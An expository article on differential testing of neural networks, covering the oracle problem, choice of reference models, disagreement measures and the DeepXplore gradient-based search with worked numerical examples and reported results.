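# Differential testing of neural networks: finding inputs on which separately trained models disagree

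## Why compare networks when the right answer is unknown

Differential testing is a way to look for errors in neural networks without knowing the right answers in advance. A tester gives the same inputs to two or more networks that do the same job, such as reading handwritten digits, and examines those on which their answers differ. If one network reads a clearly written digit as 4 and another reads it as 9, at least one of them is wrong, and the tester knows this before anyone looks at the image. The method comes from software engineering. In *DeepXplore*, Pei, Cao and colleagues (2017) brought it to deep neural networks and tried it on classifiers of digits and photographs, malware detectors and networks that steer a car.

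A neural network is a program whose behaviour depends on a large set of numerical weights. Training adjusts the weights until the outputs fit a set of examples, usually with answers supplied by people. Two teams working on the same task will rarely use the same examples, arrangement of layers and training settings, so their networks will agree on most inputs and disagree on some. Differential testing searches for the inputs on which they disagree.

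### The oracle problem

Testing a program means running it on an input and judging the output, which requires a test oracle, a source of the correct output for that input. *The Oracle Problem in Software Testing*, by Barr, Harman and colleagues, traces the term to 1978. A formal specification can serve as an oracle. Without one, a person usually has to check the outputs by hand, which limits how much testing anyone does. Better ways of generating inputs do not help, since they only produce more outputs to check.

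This problem is severe for neural networks. The programmer of a payroll system writes a rule for overtime, and a tester can check the output against it. Ben Braiek and Khomh (2018), in *On Testing Machine Learning Programs*, point out that a learned program gets its rules from data, so a tester has no complete specification to consult. The task can be stated ("name the digit in this image"), but no document gives the right digit for each arrangement of pixels. A greyscale image of 28 by 28 pixels, the format of the standard MNIST collection of handwritten digits, has about 10^1,888 possible arrangements.

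Testers usually rely instead on a test set, for which people label some thousands of inputs, and count how many the network gets right. Ben Braiek and Khomh describe manual labelling as expensive, slow and prone to error. Even experts struggle with some tasks. In an example from Pei and colleagues, a security professional has trouble telling whether an executable file is malicious without running it, and running each file under observation also takes considerable resources.

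A test set also doesn't show how a model behaves on inputs outside it. In *Finding Deviated Behaviors of the Compressed DNN Models for Image Classifications* (2021), Tian, Zhang and colleagues compared LeNet-4, a small digit classifier, with a quantised copy, which stores its weights with fewer bits so that it can run on cheaper hardware. Both scored 99.21 per cent on the MNIST test set, yet the researchers produced images that the original correctly classified as 4 and the copy classified as 9 or 6.

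### A second program in place of the answer

In 1981, Davis and Weyuker proposed a way to test programs without an oracle. They had in mind programs that people write because nobody knows the answer. They suggested running the program and a second version of it, called a pseudo-oracle, and comparing the results. A different team might write the second version, perhaps in a different programming language.

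*Differential Testing for Software* (McKeeman, 1998) describes a routine for finding bugs in C compilers, which translate C source code into code a machine can run, by comparing their results. A generator wrote random C programs, several compilers translated each one, and the test system compared what the translated programs printed. One test from the paper is the expression `x != 0 ? x/x : 1`, which divides x by itself if x is not zero and otherwise gives 1. The value is 1 for any integer x, but one compiler produced code that gave something else.

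That expression is so short that anyone who knows C can see the fault without a second compiler. But the generated programs typically ran to 500 or 600 lines, and working out by hand what one should print would mean following every step the computer takes. Comparing the compilers picked out the few programs worth examining. An automatic procedure then shortened each of them, keeping a cut only if the compilers still differed, until a few lines remained for a person to judge. McKeeman described this as trading computer time for human effort, since people still decide what is right, but only where the compilers differ. He also reported that most of the bugs were in the comparison compilers rather than those of his own company, DIGITAL, so a difference does not necessarily mean that the program under test is wrong.

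*Finding and Understanding Bugs in C Compilers* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2011) explains when a difference between programs implies a fault. Deterministic programs that implement the same specification must give the same result for the same valid input, so if their results differ, at least one program is faulty. Ensuring that the input is valid is hard in C, because the 1999 standard leaves 191 kinds of behaviour undefined and 52 unspecified, and correct compilers may differ on any of them. Yang and colleagues built their program generator, Csmith, to avoid or neutralise all of these behaviours, so that each test program had exactly one meaning. In three years they reported more than 325 previously unknown bugs.

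Neural networks meet these conditions less well. Compiler writers can settle a disagreement between compilers by checking the C standard, but when two image classifiers disagree, a person generally has to decide the right label. Some inputs, like C programs with undefined behaviour, may also have no right answer. If two networks disagree on a scrawl halfway between a 4 and a 9, neither has necessarily made an error. A disagreement is therefore evidence of a fault only if the input is valid, meaning that it belongs to the task and a competent person could label it.

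### Decision boundaries

Most networks in this literature are classifiers, which sort inputs into a fixed list of classes. For an input x and n classes, a classifier f returns n scores, f(x) = (p₁, …, pₙ), that add up to 1, and its answer is the class with the highest score. As x changes gradually, the scores shift and the answer may change. The decision boundary is the set of inputs where the answer changes, and there two or more classes tie for the highest score. Weißl, Abdellatif and colleagues (2024), in *Targeted Deep Learning System Boundary Testing*, also count inputs with nearly equal scores as boundary inputs.

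Testers of ordinary software have long targeted boundaries. Feldt and Dobslaw (2019), in *Towards Automated Boundary Value Testing with Program Derivatives and Search*, describe boundary value testing as using inputs at which behaviour is expected to change the most. For a method that adds two integers, Weißl and colleagues list five values to try for each argument, which gives 25 combinations: the minimum, the value just above it, an ordinary value in the middle, the value just below the maximum, and the maximum. Testers can choose these values because they know the limits of the range. *Boundary Value Exploration for Software Analysis* (2020) distinguishes expected boundaries, which come from a specification or from analysis, from the software's actual boundaries, and defines boundary value testing as checking whether the two coincide. A search can find a digit classifier's actual boundary,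 but nobody can write down the expected one, because no rule gives the pixel at which a 4 becomes a 9. Differential testing instead compares the actual boundaries of separately trained networks with each other.

As a toy example, suppose a single number x, from 0 to 1, measures how closed the top of a handwritten digit is, so that 4s have low values and 9s have high ones. Network A answers 9 when x is above 0.50 and 4 otherwise. Network B does the same with a threshold of 0.56, so the two disagree only between 0.50 and 0.56. If people would place the boundary between 4 and 9 at 0.53, A is wrong from 0.50 to 0.53 and B is wrong from 0.53 to 0.56, so comparing the networks reveals every error. If people would place it at 0.60, both networks wrongly answer 9 between 0.56 and 0.60, and comparing them misses those errors.

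The same reasoning holds for images with thousands of pixels. If we gradually change an input that gets the same answer from both networks, neither answer changes until the input crosses a boundary. The networks can first disagree only when the input crosses a boundary of one network and the other network's answer does not change in the same way. Pei and colleagues therefore describe their search as looking for inputs that lie between the networks' decision boundaries. Being near a boundary is not enough, because where the two boundaries run together, an input can be near both and still get the same answer from each network. The more similar the boundaries are, the narrower the region between them and the harder the search.

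Boundary testing can also use a single network. *Model-based Exploration of the Frontier of Behaviours for Deep Learning System Testing* (2020) introduced DeepJanus, a tool that looks for pairs of similar inputs on which one network behaves differently. Each pair shows an engineer where the boundary is, and the engineer must then judge whether that location is plausible. A second network's outputs can serve as a comparison, though they may also be wrong.

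### What two answers can mean

A disagreement input is one on which the compared networks give different answers; papers also call it a difference-inducing or triggering input. When two networks are given an input with one right answer, there are five possible outcomes. The table shows them for an invented case in which network A is wrong on 100 of 10,000 inputs and network B is wrong on 120. Both are wrong on 40 inputs, and they give the same wrong answer on 30 of those.

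| Outcome | Do the answers differ? | Inputs |
|---|---|---|
| Both right | No | 9,820 |
| Only A wrong | Yes | 60 |
| Only B wrong | Yes | 80 |
| Both wrong, with different answers | Yes | 10 |
| Both wrong, with the same answer | No | 30 |

At least one network fails on 180 inputs (100 + 120 − 40), and the two networks disagree on 150 of these. A tester who labels only those 150 finds five-sixths of the inputs on which a network fails, whereas labelling 150 inputs chosen at random would find between two and three on average. This reduction in labelling is the practical reason to use the method, and it does not depend on the second network being better than the first. With only two classes, such as malicious and benign, the fourth row is always empty, and exactly one network is right in every disagreement.

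Accuracy figures would not have revealed the 150 disagreements. Aghababaeyan, Abdellatif and colleagues (2024) stress in *DiffGAN* that networks with similar accuracy can still behave differently. A tester who knows only that A is right 99.0 per cent of the time and B 98.8 per cent can say that they disagree on between 20 and 220 inputs. The number is 20 if B is wrong on every input that A gets wrong and gives the same wrong answers, and 220 if they are never wrong on the same input.

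The number of disagreements gives a minimum for the number of errors, but no maximum. Each disagreement requires at least one error, so 150 disagreements mean that the two networks make at least 150 errors between them and that one of them makes at least 75. Calculating this minimum requires no labels. The last row counts shared errors, which are inputs on which all the compared networks give the same wrong answer. Whether there were 3 of these or 3,000, the number of disagreements would still be 150, because the outputs alone don't distinguish shared errors from the 9,820 inputs that both networks got right. Pei and colleagues thought shared errors were unlikely because most networks are built and trained independently, but comparing the networks' outputs can't check that assumption.

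The example also shows that a second network is a poor oracle if a tester simply trusts it. Let A be the network under test and B the reference network it is compared with. Barr and colleagues call an oracle sound if it accepts only correct behaviour and complete if it accepts all correct behaviour. B is neither sound nor complete, because it accepts 30 wrong answers that it shares with A and rejects 80 of A's right ones. More than half of the 150 alarms against A would therefore be false.

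### Disagreement inputs and adversarial examples

Disagreement inputs are easy to confuse with the better-known adversarial examples. An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered very slightly, often imperceptibly, so that one particular network gets it wrong. The attacker has no oracle to give the right answer for the altered image, but if the change is too small for a person to notice, the original label still applies. Pei and colleagues saw this reliance on small changes as a restriction, since someone would have to check the label again after any visible change. With a second network to compare against, they could darken a whole scene or cover part of it and still detect a difference automatically.

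An attack on network f also succeeds under a different condition, when f(x) differs from the true label, whereas a differential test of f and g succeeds when f(x) differs from g(x). Both networks can easily give the same wrong label, in which case only the attack succeeds. In a preliminary experiment, Tian and colleagues used two standard attacks, FGSM and CW, to make adversarial examples for three compressed MNIST networks. On average, only 18.6 of 10,000 examples made the original and its compressed copy disagree. Aghababaeyan and colleagues, who give the figure as 18, cite this result as a reason to leave adversarial inputs out of their own tests. Ordinary images did not do much worse, since for two other pairs the original and its quantised copy disagreed on 9 and 5 of the 10,000 MNIST test images.

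If an adversarial image fools one network of a pair and the two still agree, both must have given the same wrong answer. So if the attacks worked as intended, nearly all of those 10,000 images were shared errors, which a differential test would have missed. This is hard to reconcile with Tian and colleagues' remark, made alongside the figure, that compression can defend against adversarial images, because a copy that resisted the attack would have disagreed with its original. The figure also shouldn't be generalized to all networks. A compressed copy inherits most of its decision boundary from the original, so an image that fools one will often fool the other, whereas separately trained networks are less likely to share errors.

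## Choosing the networks and defining a disagreement

Before running a differential test, the tester chooses a reference network and decides how far apart two answers must be to count as different. A classifier may disagree rarely with one reference and often with another, even though its own errors are the same in both comparisons. A count of disagreements therefore means little unless the tester also describes the reference.

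### Kinds of reference network

The most similar model to compare a network with is the same network retrained with a different random seed, the number that fixes the random choices in training, such as the starting weights. Developers pick the seed arbitrarily, so if an answer changes with it, the data and the design did not determine that answer. *Similarity of Neural Network Models* (2023), a survey of ways to compare networks, cites several studies in which changing only the seed substantially altered the outputs.

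A reference with a different architecture, meaning a different arrangement of layers, can reveal errors that come from the design. Pei and colleagues used such references for all five of their tasks, with three networks for each. For photographs they took three published networks, VGG-16, VGG-19 and ResNet50, and for malicious PDF files they trained networks with two, three and four hidden layers. The three networks for each task learned from the same data. If that data contained a systematic mistake, all three probably learned it, and comparing them would not reveal it.

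Training the networks on different data helps with that problem. In one experiment, Pei and colleagues compared a digit classifier with a second one trained on data in which 30 per cent of the 9s were mislabelled as 1s. A tester can also keep the data and architecture the same and change the optimiser, the procedure that adjusts the weights during training, or settings such as the number of epochs (passes through the training data). Disagreements then show which answers depend on the training procedure.

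The obvious reference for a compressed copy is the original, since the tester wants to know whether compression changed any answers. Likewise, a new version is compared with the version it replaces. A buyer choosing between networks from independent suppliers can compare them to find where each one fails, even if their accuracy is similar. Aghababaeyan and colleagues designed their method for this case, in which the tester can usually see only the outputs. They also mention checking whether a supposedly original model derives from someone else's, in which case too few disagreements would be suspicious.

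### Near-copies and weak references

A reference that is too similar to the network under test produces few disagreements. Pei and colleagues tested how similar two networks could be before their search failed. They trained LeNet-1, a small digit classifier, for 10 epochs on 60,000 images, and made variants that differed from it in the number of training images, the number of filters (small pattern detectors that scan the image) in each convolutional layer, or the number of epochs. The search started from 100 inputs and changed each one in at most 1,000 steps. The table gives the average number of steps to the first disagreement.

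| Difference from the original LeNet-1 | Steps to the first disagreement |
|---|---|
| 1, 100, 1,000 or 10,000 training images | None within 1,000; 616; 504; 257 |
| 1, 2, 3 or 4 filters per layer | 70; 54; 33; 19 |
| 5, 10, 20 or 40 epochs | 454; 434; 349; 210 |

In every row, a larger difference made the search shorter. Filters had by far the strongest effect, but design may not be the only cause. Layers of different sizes cannot start from the same random weights, so changing the filters also changes the starting point of training. The failure with a single training image may not generalise, since the survey also cites work in which changing one training example substantially changed a network's outputs.

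A near-copy also shares most of the original's faults, so the few disagreements between them come from a small and unrepresentative part of the original's errors, even with a faster search. If LeNet-1 reads a certain style of 7 as a 1, a variant trained on 59,999 of the same 60,000 images almost certainly does too.

A weak reference causes the opposite problem. If the network under test is wrong on *a* inputs and the reference is wrong on a larger number *b*, then only the reference is wrong on at least *b* − *a* inputs. Someone has to check each of these disagreements, but none reveals a fault in the network under test. This is one reason to compare networks of similar accuracy, as Aghababaeyan and colleagues do. Their eight pairs differ in accuracy by 0.24 to 3.68 percentage points. Four pairs classify MNIST digits and four classify CIFAR-10 images, which are small colour photographs in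 ten categories. Each test set has 10,000 images, and the networks in each pair disagreed on some of them before any search began.

| Main difference within the pair | Errors of each network | Disagreements | Possible range | Position in range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, architecture | 74 and 50 | 82 | 24–124 | 0.58 |
| MNIST, training data | 91 and 45 | 95 | 46–136 | 0.54 |
| MNIST, optimiser | 296 and 107 | 268 | 189–403 | 0.37 |
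| MNIST, other settings | 115 and 67 | 112 | 48–182 | 0.48 |
| CIFAR-10, architecture | 1,662 and 1,429 | 1,993 | 233–3,091 | 0.62 |
| CIFAR-10, training data | 698 and 673 | 618 | 25–1,371 | 0.44 |
| CIFAR-10, optimiser | 1,090 and 722 | 959 | 368–1,812 | 0.41 |
| CIFAR-10, other settings | 1,915 and 1,662 | 1,750 | 253–3,577 | 0.45 |

As in the earlier example of networks A and B, the number of disagreements can range from the difference between the two error counts to their sum. *Similarity of Neural Network Models* describes min-max-normalised disagreement, which rescales the observed number so that 0 is the fewest disagreements the two error rates allow and 1 is the most.

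The correction changes the ranking. Among the MNIST pairs, the two networks with different optimisers disagree most often, on 268 images, but least relative to what their errors allow. Only the weaker network is wrong on at least 189 of those images, so labelling all 268 would reveal at most 79 of the stronger network's errors. The pair with different architectures has the highest relative disagreement on both datasets. This evidence is weak, though, because there is only one pair for each kind of difference. The "training data" pairs also differ only in how far the researchers had shifted, zoomed and rotated a third of the images.

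### Which training differences make errors less alike

In a larger study, *No One Representation to Rule Them All*, Gontijo-Lopes, Dauphin and Cubuk (2021) compared 82 models that classify ImageNet, a large set of photographs in 1,000 classes, with a ResNet-50, a standard network for the task. For the main analysis they kept only models with accuracy between 74 and 78 per cent, so that differences in quality would not distort the result. They counted the images that exactly one network of a pair classified correctly. This count is slightly lower than the number of disagreements because it leaves out images to which the two networks give different wrong labels.

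Retraining the ResNet-50 from new random weights gave a figure of 8.5 per cent. Changing settings such as the learning rate gave 8.5 to 11.3 per cent, and other architectures gave 10.3 to 14.7 per cent. Models trained on other data gave 12.5 to 23.0 per cent. ALIGN, which learned from images paired with text and was not trained on ImageNet's labels, had the highest figure.

If we know both networks' accuracies and the share of images on which exactly one of them is right, we can calculate the share on which only the reference is right. On those images, the reference exposes an error of the ResNet-50. The table takes the ResNet-50's accuracy as 76.2 per cent and adds CLIP-S, another model trained on images and text, which is much less accurate than the rest when used without ImageNet training.

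| Reference for the ResNet-50 | Its accuracy (%) | Exactly one right (%) | Only the reference right (%) | Error consistency κ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same network, new random start | 76.2 | 8.5 | 4.3 | 0.77 |
| SimCLR (same images, other training objective) | 75.6 | 12.8 | 6.1 | 0.65 |
| ViT-B/16 (other architecture) | 74.6 | 14.7 | 6.5 | 0.60 |
| ALIGN (other data and objective) | 75.5 | 23.0 | 11.1 | 0.37 |
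| CLIP-S (other data and objective, weak) | 63.3 | 26.8 | 6.9 | 0.38 |

ALIGN exposes more than two and a half times as many of the ResNet-50's errors as a retrained copy does. CLIP-S also exposes more than the copy, despite being 13 points less accurate, so a weak reference can still be useful if its training was different enough. However, CLIP-S is less efficient than ALIGN, because only about a quarter of the images in its row are ResNet-50 errors, compared with about half for ALIGN.

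The last column gives error consistency (κ), which corrects for chance agreement. Two accurate networks will often both be right even if their errors are unrelated. *LAION-C* (2025) explains that error consistency measures how far the networks' agreement on which images are right and wrong exceeds what their accuracies alone would produce. If o is the observed share of images on which both networks are right or both are wrong, and e is the share expected by chance, then κ = (o − e)/(1 − e). A value of 1 means that the networks fail on exactly the same images, and 0 means that their failures coincide no more than chance predicts. ALIGN and CLIP-S get almost the same κ although their accuracies are far apart, because the measure removes most of the effect of accuracy. Even these two values are well above 0. In *LAION-C*, a benchmark of unusual images, κ between models and people ranged from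 0.15 to 0.45. The comparison is rough because the images were different, but it suggests that models trained very differently can differ from each other about as much as models differ from people.

The effect of new data is hard to isolate because, as Gontijo-Lopes and colleagues note, a model trained on other data usually also has another architecture, objective and settings. They add that the models with the least similar errors tend to differ in both data and objective. More data of the same kind seems to add little, since their ViT-S/16, trained in the usual way on a larger version of ImageNet, had a figure of only 12.5 per cent, lower than that of some models trained on the standard ImageNet. The choice of reference also affects where the disagreements fall. CLIP-S with a classifier fitted to ImageNet did better on human-made objects, while the ResNet-50 did better on nature.

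In a smaller study, *Quantifying Correlations of Machine Learning Models*, Li, Sarna and Lin (2025) held the data fixed and varied the type of model. On CIFAR-10, the errors of two simple neural networks were strongly correlated, as were those of two convolutional networks, but the correlation between the two types was weak. This supports choosing a reference from a different family instead of a larger or smaller network from the same family. They trained on only 2,000 images and did not try to make the models accurate, so the size of the effect may be different for networks that people would deploy.

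A buyer rarely knows what data or components two suppliers have in common, so using an independent supplier may not provide all these differences. In *Ecosystem-level Analysis of Deployed Machine Learning Reveals Homogeneous Outcomes*, Toups, Bommasani and colleagues (2023) examined commercial systems from companies including Google, Microsoft, Amazon and Baidu, with three systems for each task. In four datasets, the task was to judge whether a text was positive or negative. With only two possible answers, when all three systems were wrong about a text, they gave the same wrong answer. Such texts made up between 32 and 59 per cent of the most accurate system's errors, depending on the dataset. On one dataset, all three systems were wrong on 6.5 per cent of texts, compared with about 0.3 per cent if their errors had been independent.

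Comparing networks' answers on a small labelled sample is a safer way to choose a reference than measuring how similarly the networks represent the same inputs. Researchers have many measures of representational similarity, and *Objective drives the consistency of representational similarity across datasets* (2024) applies such measures to 64 vision models. But Gontijo-Lopes and colleagues found that one common measure did not correlate well with error consistency.

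### What counts as a different answer

Two classifiers usually count as disagreeing if their highest-scoring classes differ. This only works if both use the same list of classes. When Gontijo-Lopes and colleagues translated the original labels of a model called BiT into ImageNet's, it scored 65.6 per cent, whereas a version trained further on ImageNet's own labels scored 82.9 per cent. Some of the first version's disagreements with other networks would therefore come from differences between the label lists rather than a failure to recognise the object.

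The share of inputs on which the networks' top classes differ can also mislead when one class is very common. In the Drebin collection of Android apps, which Pei and colleagues used, about 96 per cent of the apps are benign. Two detectors that each flagged 4 per cent of apps at random would agree about 92 per cent of the time. Cohen's kappa corrects for this chance agreement. It applies the formula for κ given above to the networks' answers, with e calculated from how often each network gives each answer. Unlike error consistency, it doesn't require correct labels.

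Comparing only the top class ignores the other scores. Suppose two networks give three classes the scores (0.48, 0.47, 0.05) and (0.47, 0.48, 0.05). They disagree on the top class, but the Euclidean distance between the two lists of scores is only 0.01. On another input they give (0.90, 0.05, 0.05) and (0.50, 0.25, 0.25). They agree on the top class, but the distance is 0.49 because the second network is much less certain. Such differences in confidence can indicate that a search is getting close to a disagreement, but a large distance alone does not mean that either answer is wrong.

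Aghababaeyan and colleagues combine the two ideas by taking the Euclidean distance and adding 1 if the top classes differ. This always ranks a disagreement above an agreement, since two lists of probabilities with the same top class are always less than 1 apart. Another common choice is the Jensen–Shannon divergence. For probability lists p and q with average m, it is ½ Σ pᵢ log(pᵢ/mᵢ) + ½ Σ qᵢ log(qᵢ/mᵢ), which is 0 if the lists are identical and grows as they separate. It gives more weight than Euclidean distance to a class to which one network assigns some probability and the other almost none.

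Using any of these distances assumes that a score of 0.9 means the same thing in both networks, which is often false. Gontijo-Lopes and colleagues had to rescale each model's confidence by a constant, called a temperature, before combining the models. In their main comparison, the temperatures ranged from 0.3 to 1.7. Such rescaling leaves the top class unchanged but can change the distance greatly.

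A network that steers a car outputs an angle, and two networks f and g will almost never give exactly the same angle, so the tester needs a tolerance t and counts a disagreement when |f(x) − g(x)| > t. Pei and colleagues illustrate the idea with a road scene in which the correct turn is left and a network steers right after the image is darkened, but they do not state a numerical tolerance. Comparing only the direction of the turn would be a poor rule, because one degree left and one degree right are practically the same, while the difference between 5 and 40 degrees left could determine whether the car stays on the road.

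One principled way to set the tolerance is to make it twice the largest acceptable error. If two angles are d apart, at least one of them is off by d/2 or more, whatever the correct angle is. If an error of up to 3 degrees is acceptable on a given road, any difference above 6 degrees means that at least one network has made an unacceptable error. A smaller tolerance catches more faults but also flags pairs of acceptable answers. This reasoning assumes a single correct angle. When a driver could pass an obstacle on either side, two very different angles may both be right.

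Where the output is free text, even deciding whether two answers mean the same thing is difficult.

### Two networks or more

When two networks disagree, a third can identify the outlier, although the majority may be wrong. It can also expose errors that the first two share. These benefits depend on the third network differing in the ways described above, because a retrained copy of the first would mostly make the same predictions.

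With more than two networks, the pairwise counts don't determine how many inputs need checking. If each pair among three networks disagrees on 100 inputs, there are 300 pairwise disagreements. An input on which one network differs from the other two accounts for two of these, and an input on which all three differ accounts for three, so there are between 100 and 150 distinct inputs to check. *Similarity of Neural Network Models* calls the share of inputs on which any pair disagrees the ambiguity of the group, and the highest disagreement rate of any single pair its discrepancy. Adding a network can never lower the ambiguity, so a larger group can find more errors but can also create more labelling work.

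Larger groups also let a tester rank the inputs, for example by label entropy. This is the sum of −s log s over the answers, where s is the share of networks giving each answer. It is 0 when all the networks agree, 0.33 when nine out of ten agree, and 0.69 when they split evenly between two answers. A tester looking for faults in one network would start with the inputs on which it disagrees with all the others, while one looking for unclear images would start with the even splits.

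With continuous outputs, two networks can both agree with a third but disagree with each other, which is impossible with class labels. If the tolerance is 4 degrees, networks that steer at 0 and 6 degrees disagree, but both agree with one that steers at 3 degrees. There is no majority in this case, so the tester has to compare each angle with a central value such as the median, or treat the spread from lowest to highest as the disagreement.

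## Searching with gradients: DeepXplore and its method

DeepXplore generates new inputs on which networks disagree, whereas running the networks on an existing test set finds only the disagreements in that set. It starts with an input on which all the networks agree and changes it in small steps until one of them gives a different answer. It uses the networks' gradients to choose each step. This makes the search white-box, because the tester needs every network's weights as well as its answers.

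For an image classifier, the gradient of a score is a list with one number per pixel, giving the rate at which the score would rise if that pixel became slightly brighter. Training uses gradients to adjust the network's weights, whereas DeepXplore keeps the weights fixed and uses gradients to adjust the image. This takes much less time than training. Pei and colleagues report that training VGG-16 can take seven days on one graphics card, while running it on one image and computing the gradients takes about 0.12 seconds.

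### The algorithm

DeepXplore needs at least two networks and a pool of unlabelled starting inputs. For each starting input x, it works as follows.

1. It notes the class c that all the networks give to x.
2. It picks one network, j, at random. The search will try to change this network's answer while the others keep theirs.
3. It picks a neuron that none of the inputs saved so far has activated.
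4. It computes the gradient of the objective given below.
5. It alters the gradient wherever following it would make the input unrealistic, multiplies the result by a step size s, and adds it to x.
6. If network j now disagrees with the others, it saves x and goes on to the next starting input. Otherwise it returns to step 3.

The objective, which each step tries to increase, is

obj(x) = Σₖ≠ⱼ Fₖ(x)[c] − λ₁ · Fⱼ(x)[c] + λ₂ · fₙ(x)

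Here Fₖ(x)[c] is the score that network k gives to class c, and fₙ(x) is the output of the chosen neuron. The sum rises when the other networks become more confident in c, and the λ₁ term rises when network j becomes less confident in it. The sum is needed because a search that only lowered j's confidence would be an ordinary attack on j, and the other networks might misclassify the changed image in the same way. Without the λ₁ term, nothing would push j towards a different answer.

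The part with λ₂ pushes up the output of an inactive neuron, which is meant to make the saved inputs exercise more of the network. A neuron is a small unit in one of the network's layers that combines the outputs of earlier units into a single number, and Pei and colleagues call it activated if that number exceeds a threshold t. They define the neuron coverage of a set of inputs as the share of the network's neurons that at least one of the inputs activates. DeepXplore stops when the saved inputs reach a coverage that the tester has set.

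The tester has four main settings. A larger λ₁ gives more weight to changing j's answer and less to preserving the others'. A larger λ₂ gives more weight to activating new neurons and less to finding new disagreements. A larger s moves the input further at each step, and a larger t makes neurons harder to activate.

### An example with one number

Suppose the input is a single number x and there are two networks, A and B, which choose between class c and one other class. Each computes its confidence in c with a logistic function, an S-shaped curve that rises from 0 to 1:

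A(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−5(x − 2.0))) and B(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−5(x − 2.4)))

The 5 sets the steepness of the curves. A predicts c when x is above 2.0 and B predicts c when x is above 2.4, so they disagree only between these values. The search starts at x = 3.0, where both predict c. Let the randomly chosen network be B, with λ₁ = 1, λ₂ = 0 and s = 1. The objective is then A(x) − B(x), and its gradient is 5A(1 − A) − 5B(1 − B).

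At x = 3.0 the gradient is 0.033 − 0.226 = −0.193. B's term is larger because x is closer to B's boundary, where B's curve is steeper. Reducing x therefore lowers B's confidence faster than A's, and the search moves to about 2.81. The gradient there is −0.425, which takes x to 2.38.

| Steps taken | x | A's confidence in c | B's confidence in c | Objective |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.00 | 0.993 | 0.953 | 0.041 |
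| 1 | 2.81 | 0.983 | 0.885 | 0.098 |
| 2 | 2.38 | 0.871 | 0.478 | 0.393 |

At 2.38, B's confidence has fallen below one half while A still answers c, so the search saves this input.

With s = 0.1, the search takes 14 steps. With s = 2, x moves to 2.61 and then to 1.14, where both networks have switched to the other class and so agree again. It then increases and jumps over the gap between the boundaries again, landing at 3.56. Raising λ₁ to 3, with s = 1, produces a disagreement in one step, at 2.36, but λ₁ = 5 sends x past both boundaries to 1.90.

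The random choice of network also affects whether the search succeeds. If the search picks A instead of B, with the original settings, the gradient has the opposite sign. The input increases to 3.19 and keeps moving away from both boundaries, so the search never finds a disagreement. This failure is less likely with an image, which can change in thousands of directions, but a practical search still needs a limit on the number of steps. DeepXplore also cycles through its starting inputs repeatedly, so a later attempt may pick a different network.

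### Keeping the input realistic

Unrestricted gradient steps would change every pixel by a different amount and produce images that no camera would take. DeepXplore prevents this by applying simple rules to the gradient before each step. If the starting input is valid and every step satisfies the rules, the final input does too, though someone still has to judge whether the rules describe realistic inputs.

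Pei and colleagues used three rules for images:

- Under the lighting rule, every pixel becomes brighter or darker by the same amount. The average of the gradient decides the direction.
- Another rule allows changes only inside one rectangle, which DeepXplore can place anywhere. This imitates an object blocking part of the camera's view.
- The dirt rule lets the search darken several tiny squares, as specks on a lens would. It never brightens them.

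The lighting rule makes the search almost as simple as the example above, because the images DeepXplore can produce from a given photograph differ only in brightness, apart from pixels that reach the limits of black or white. The step size no longer depends on the gradient's size, so a large fixed step can skip a narrow range of brightness in which the networks disagree. The rule also doesn't limit the total change, so enough steps in one direction would wash out the whole scene.

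Malware detectors need different rules because their inputs are lists of features. The Drebin data describe each Android app with 545,333 features that are either present or absent. DeepXplore leaves the app's code unchanged and may change only features from the manifest, a file in which an app declares its components and the permissions it requests. It may add an entry but not remove one, because an app without a permission it needs might stop working. In one example, the search added a Bluetooth feature and two other manifest entries to a malicious app, and a detector then classified it as benign.

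For PDF files, Pei and colleagues took their limits on each feature from earlier research and rounded the changes to whole numbers. One malicious file passed as benign after the search raised its count of actions from 0 to 21, along with other features. The search changes the list of feature counts, not the file itself, so someone would still have to build a working PDF that matches the list.

### What DeepXplore found

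Pei and colleagues ran DeepXplore on their fifteen networks, starting each run with 2,000 randomly chosen inputs. The image networks included the steering networks DAVE-orig, DAVE-norminit and DAVE-dropout, which are variants of an Nvidia design. For the counts below, only the lighting rule was applied to images. The last column gives the range of average times to the first disagreement, on a laptop with a graphics card, over all the values of s, λ₁ and λ₂ that the researchers tried.

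| Task | Networks (number of neurons) | Disagreement inputs found | Seconds to the first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digits (MNIST) | LeNet-1 (52), LeNet-4 (148), LeNet-5 (268) | 1,073; 1,968; 827 | 0.17–0.65 |
| Photographs (ImageNet) | VGG-16 (14,888), VGG-19 (16,168), ResNet50 (94,059) | 1,969; 1,976; 1,996 | 1.06–9.30 |
| Steering | DAVE-orig (1,560), DAVE-norminit (1,560), DAVE-dropout (844) | 1,720; 1,866; 1,930 | 0.50–0.74 |
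| Malicious PDFs | Two (402), three (602) and four (802) hidden layers | 1,103; 789; 1,253 | 0.05–0.25 |
| Malicious Android apps (Drebin) | Three networks (402, 102, 212) | 2,000; 2,000; 2,000 | 5.80–7.65 |

The counts add up to 24,470 disagreements from 30,000 starting inputs. Changing only the brightness made the ImageNet networks disagree on nearly every photograph. But the counts are a poor way to rank networks. LeNet-4 has more than twice as many disagreements as LeNet-5 and nearly twice as many as LeNet-1, yet its accuracy of 98.59 per cent lies between theirs. Pei and colleagues also warn that the count is a weak measure for images, because tiny changes to one image that causes a disagreement can produce many more with the same cause. They call all of these inputs erroneous behaviours, but this is right only where the altered input still has one correct answer.

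The step size affected the search on ImageNet much as it did in the one-number example. The first disagreement took 9.3 seconds to find with s = 0.01, 1.06 seconds with s = 10 and 6.66 seconds with s = 100. The step size made no difference for Android apps, because the search can only switch a feature from absent to present. The search was fastest with λ₁ = 3, the highest value tried, for digits and with λ₁ = 2 for photographs.

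Pei and colleagues conclude that a λ₂ of 0.5 tends to be best for every dataset. It was also the smallest value in that comparison, and the search generally slowed as λ₂ increased. The timings therefore show that pursuing neuron coverage delays the first disagreement, but not whether 0.5 is better than 0.

### What neuron coverage adds

Programmers often measure how much of a program's code their tests execute, since a test cannot find a fault in a line that never runs. This measure is useless for a neural network because the same few lines of arithmetic process every image. Pei and colleagues found that a single random input executed all of the code for most of their networks. A network's learned behaviour depends on its weights, so they instead counted the neurons that the inputs activated. With an activation threshold of 0.75, ten random inputs activated at most 33.1 per cent of the neurons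 in any of the fifteen networks, and no more than 1.5 per cent in the ImageNet networks.

DeepXplore also gives evidence that neuron coverage reflects what the network does. In LeNet-5, an image of a digit activated about 84 of the 268 neurons on average. Two images of the same digit shared 74 active neurons, while images of different digits shared only 46. A test set with more kinds of digit should therefore tend to have higher coverage. This reasonably supports using coverage to measure variety, but it is little evidence of whether the newly activated neurons lead to errors.

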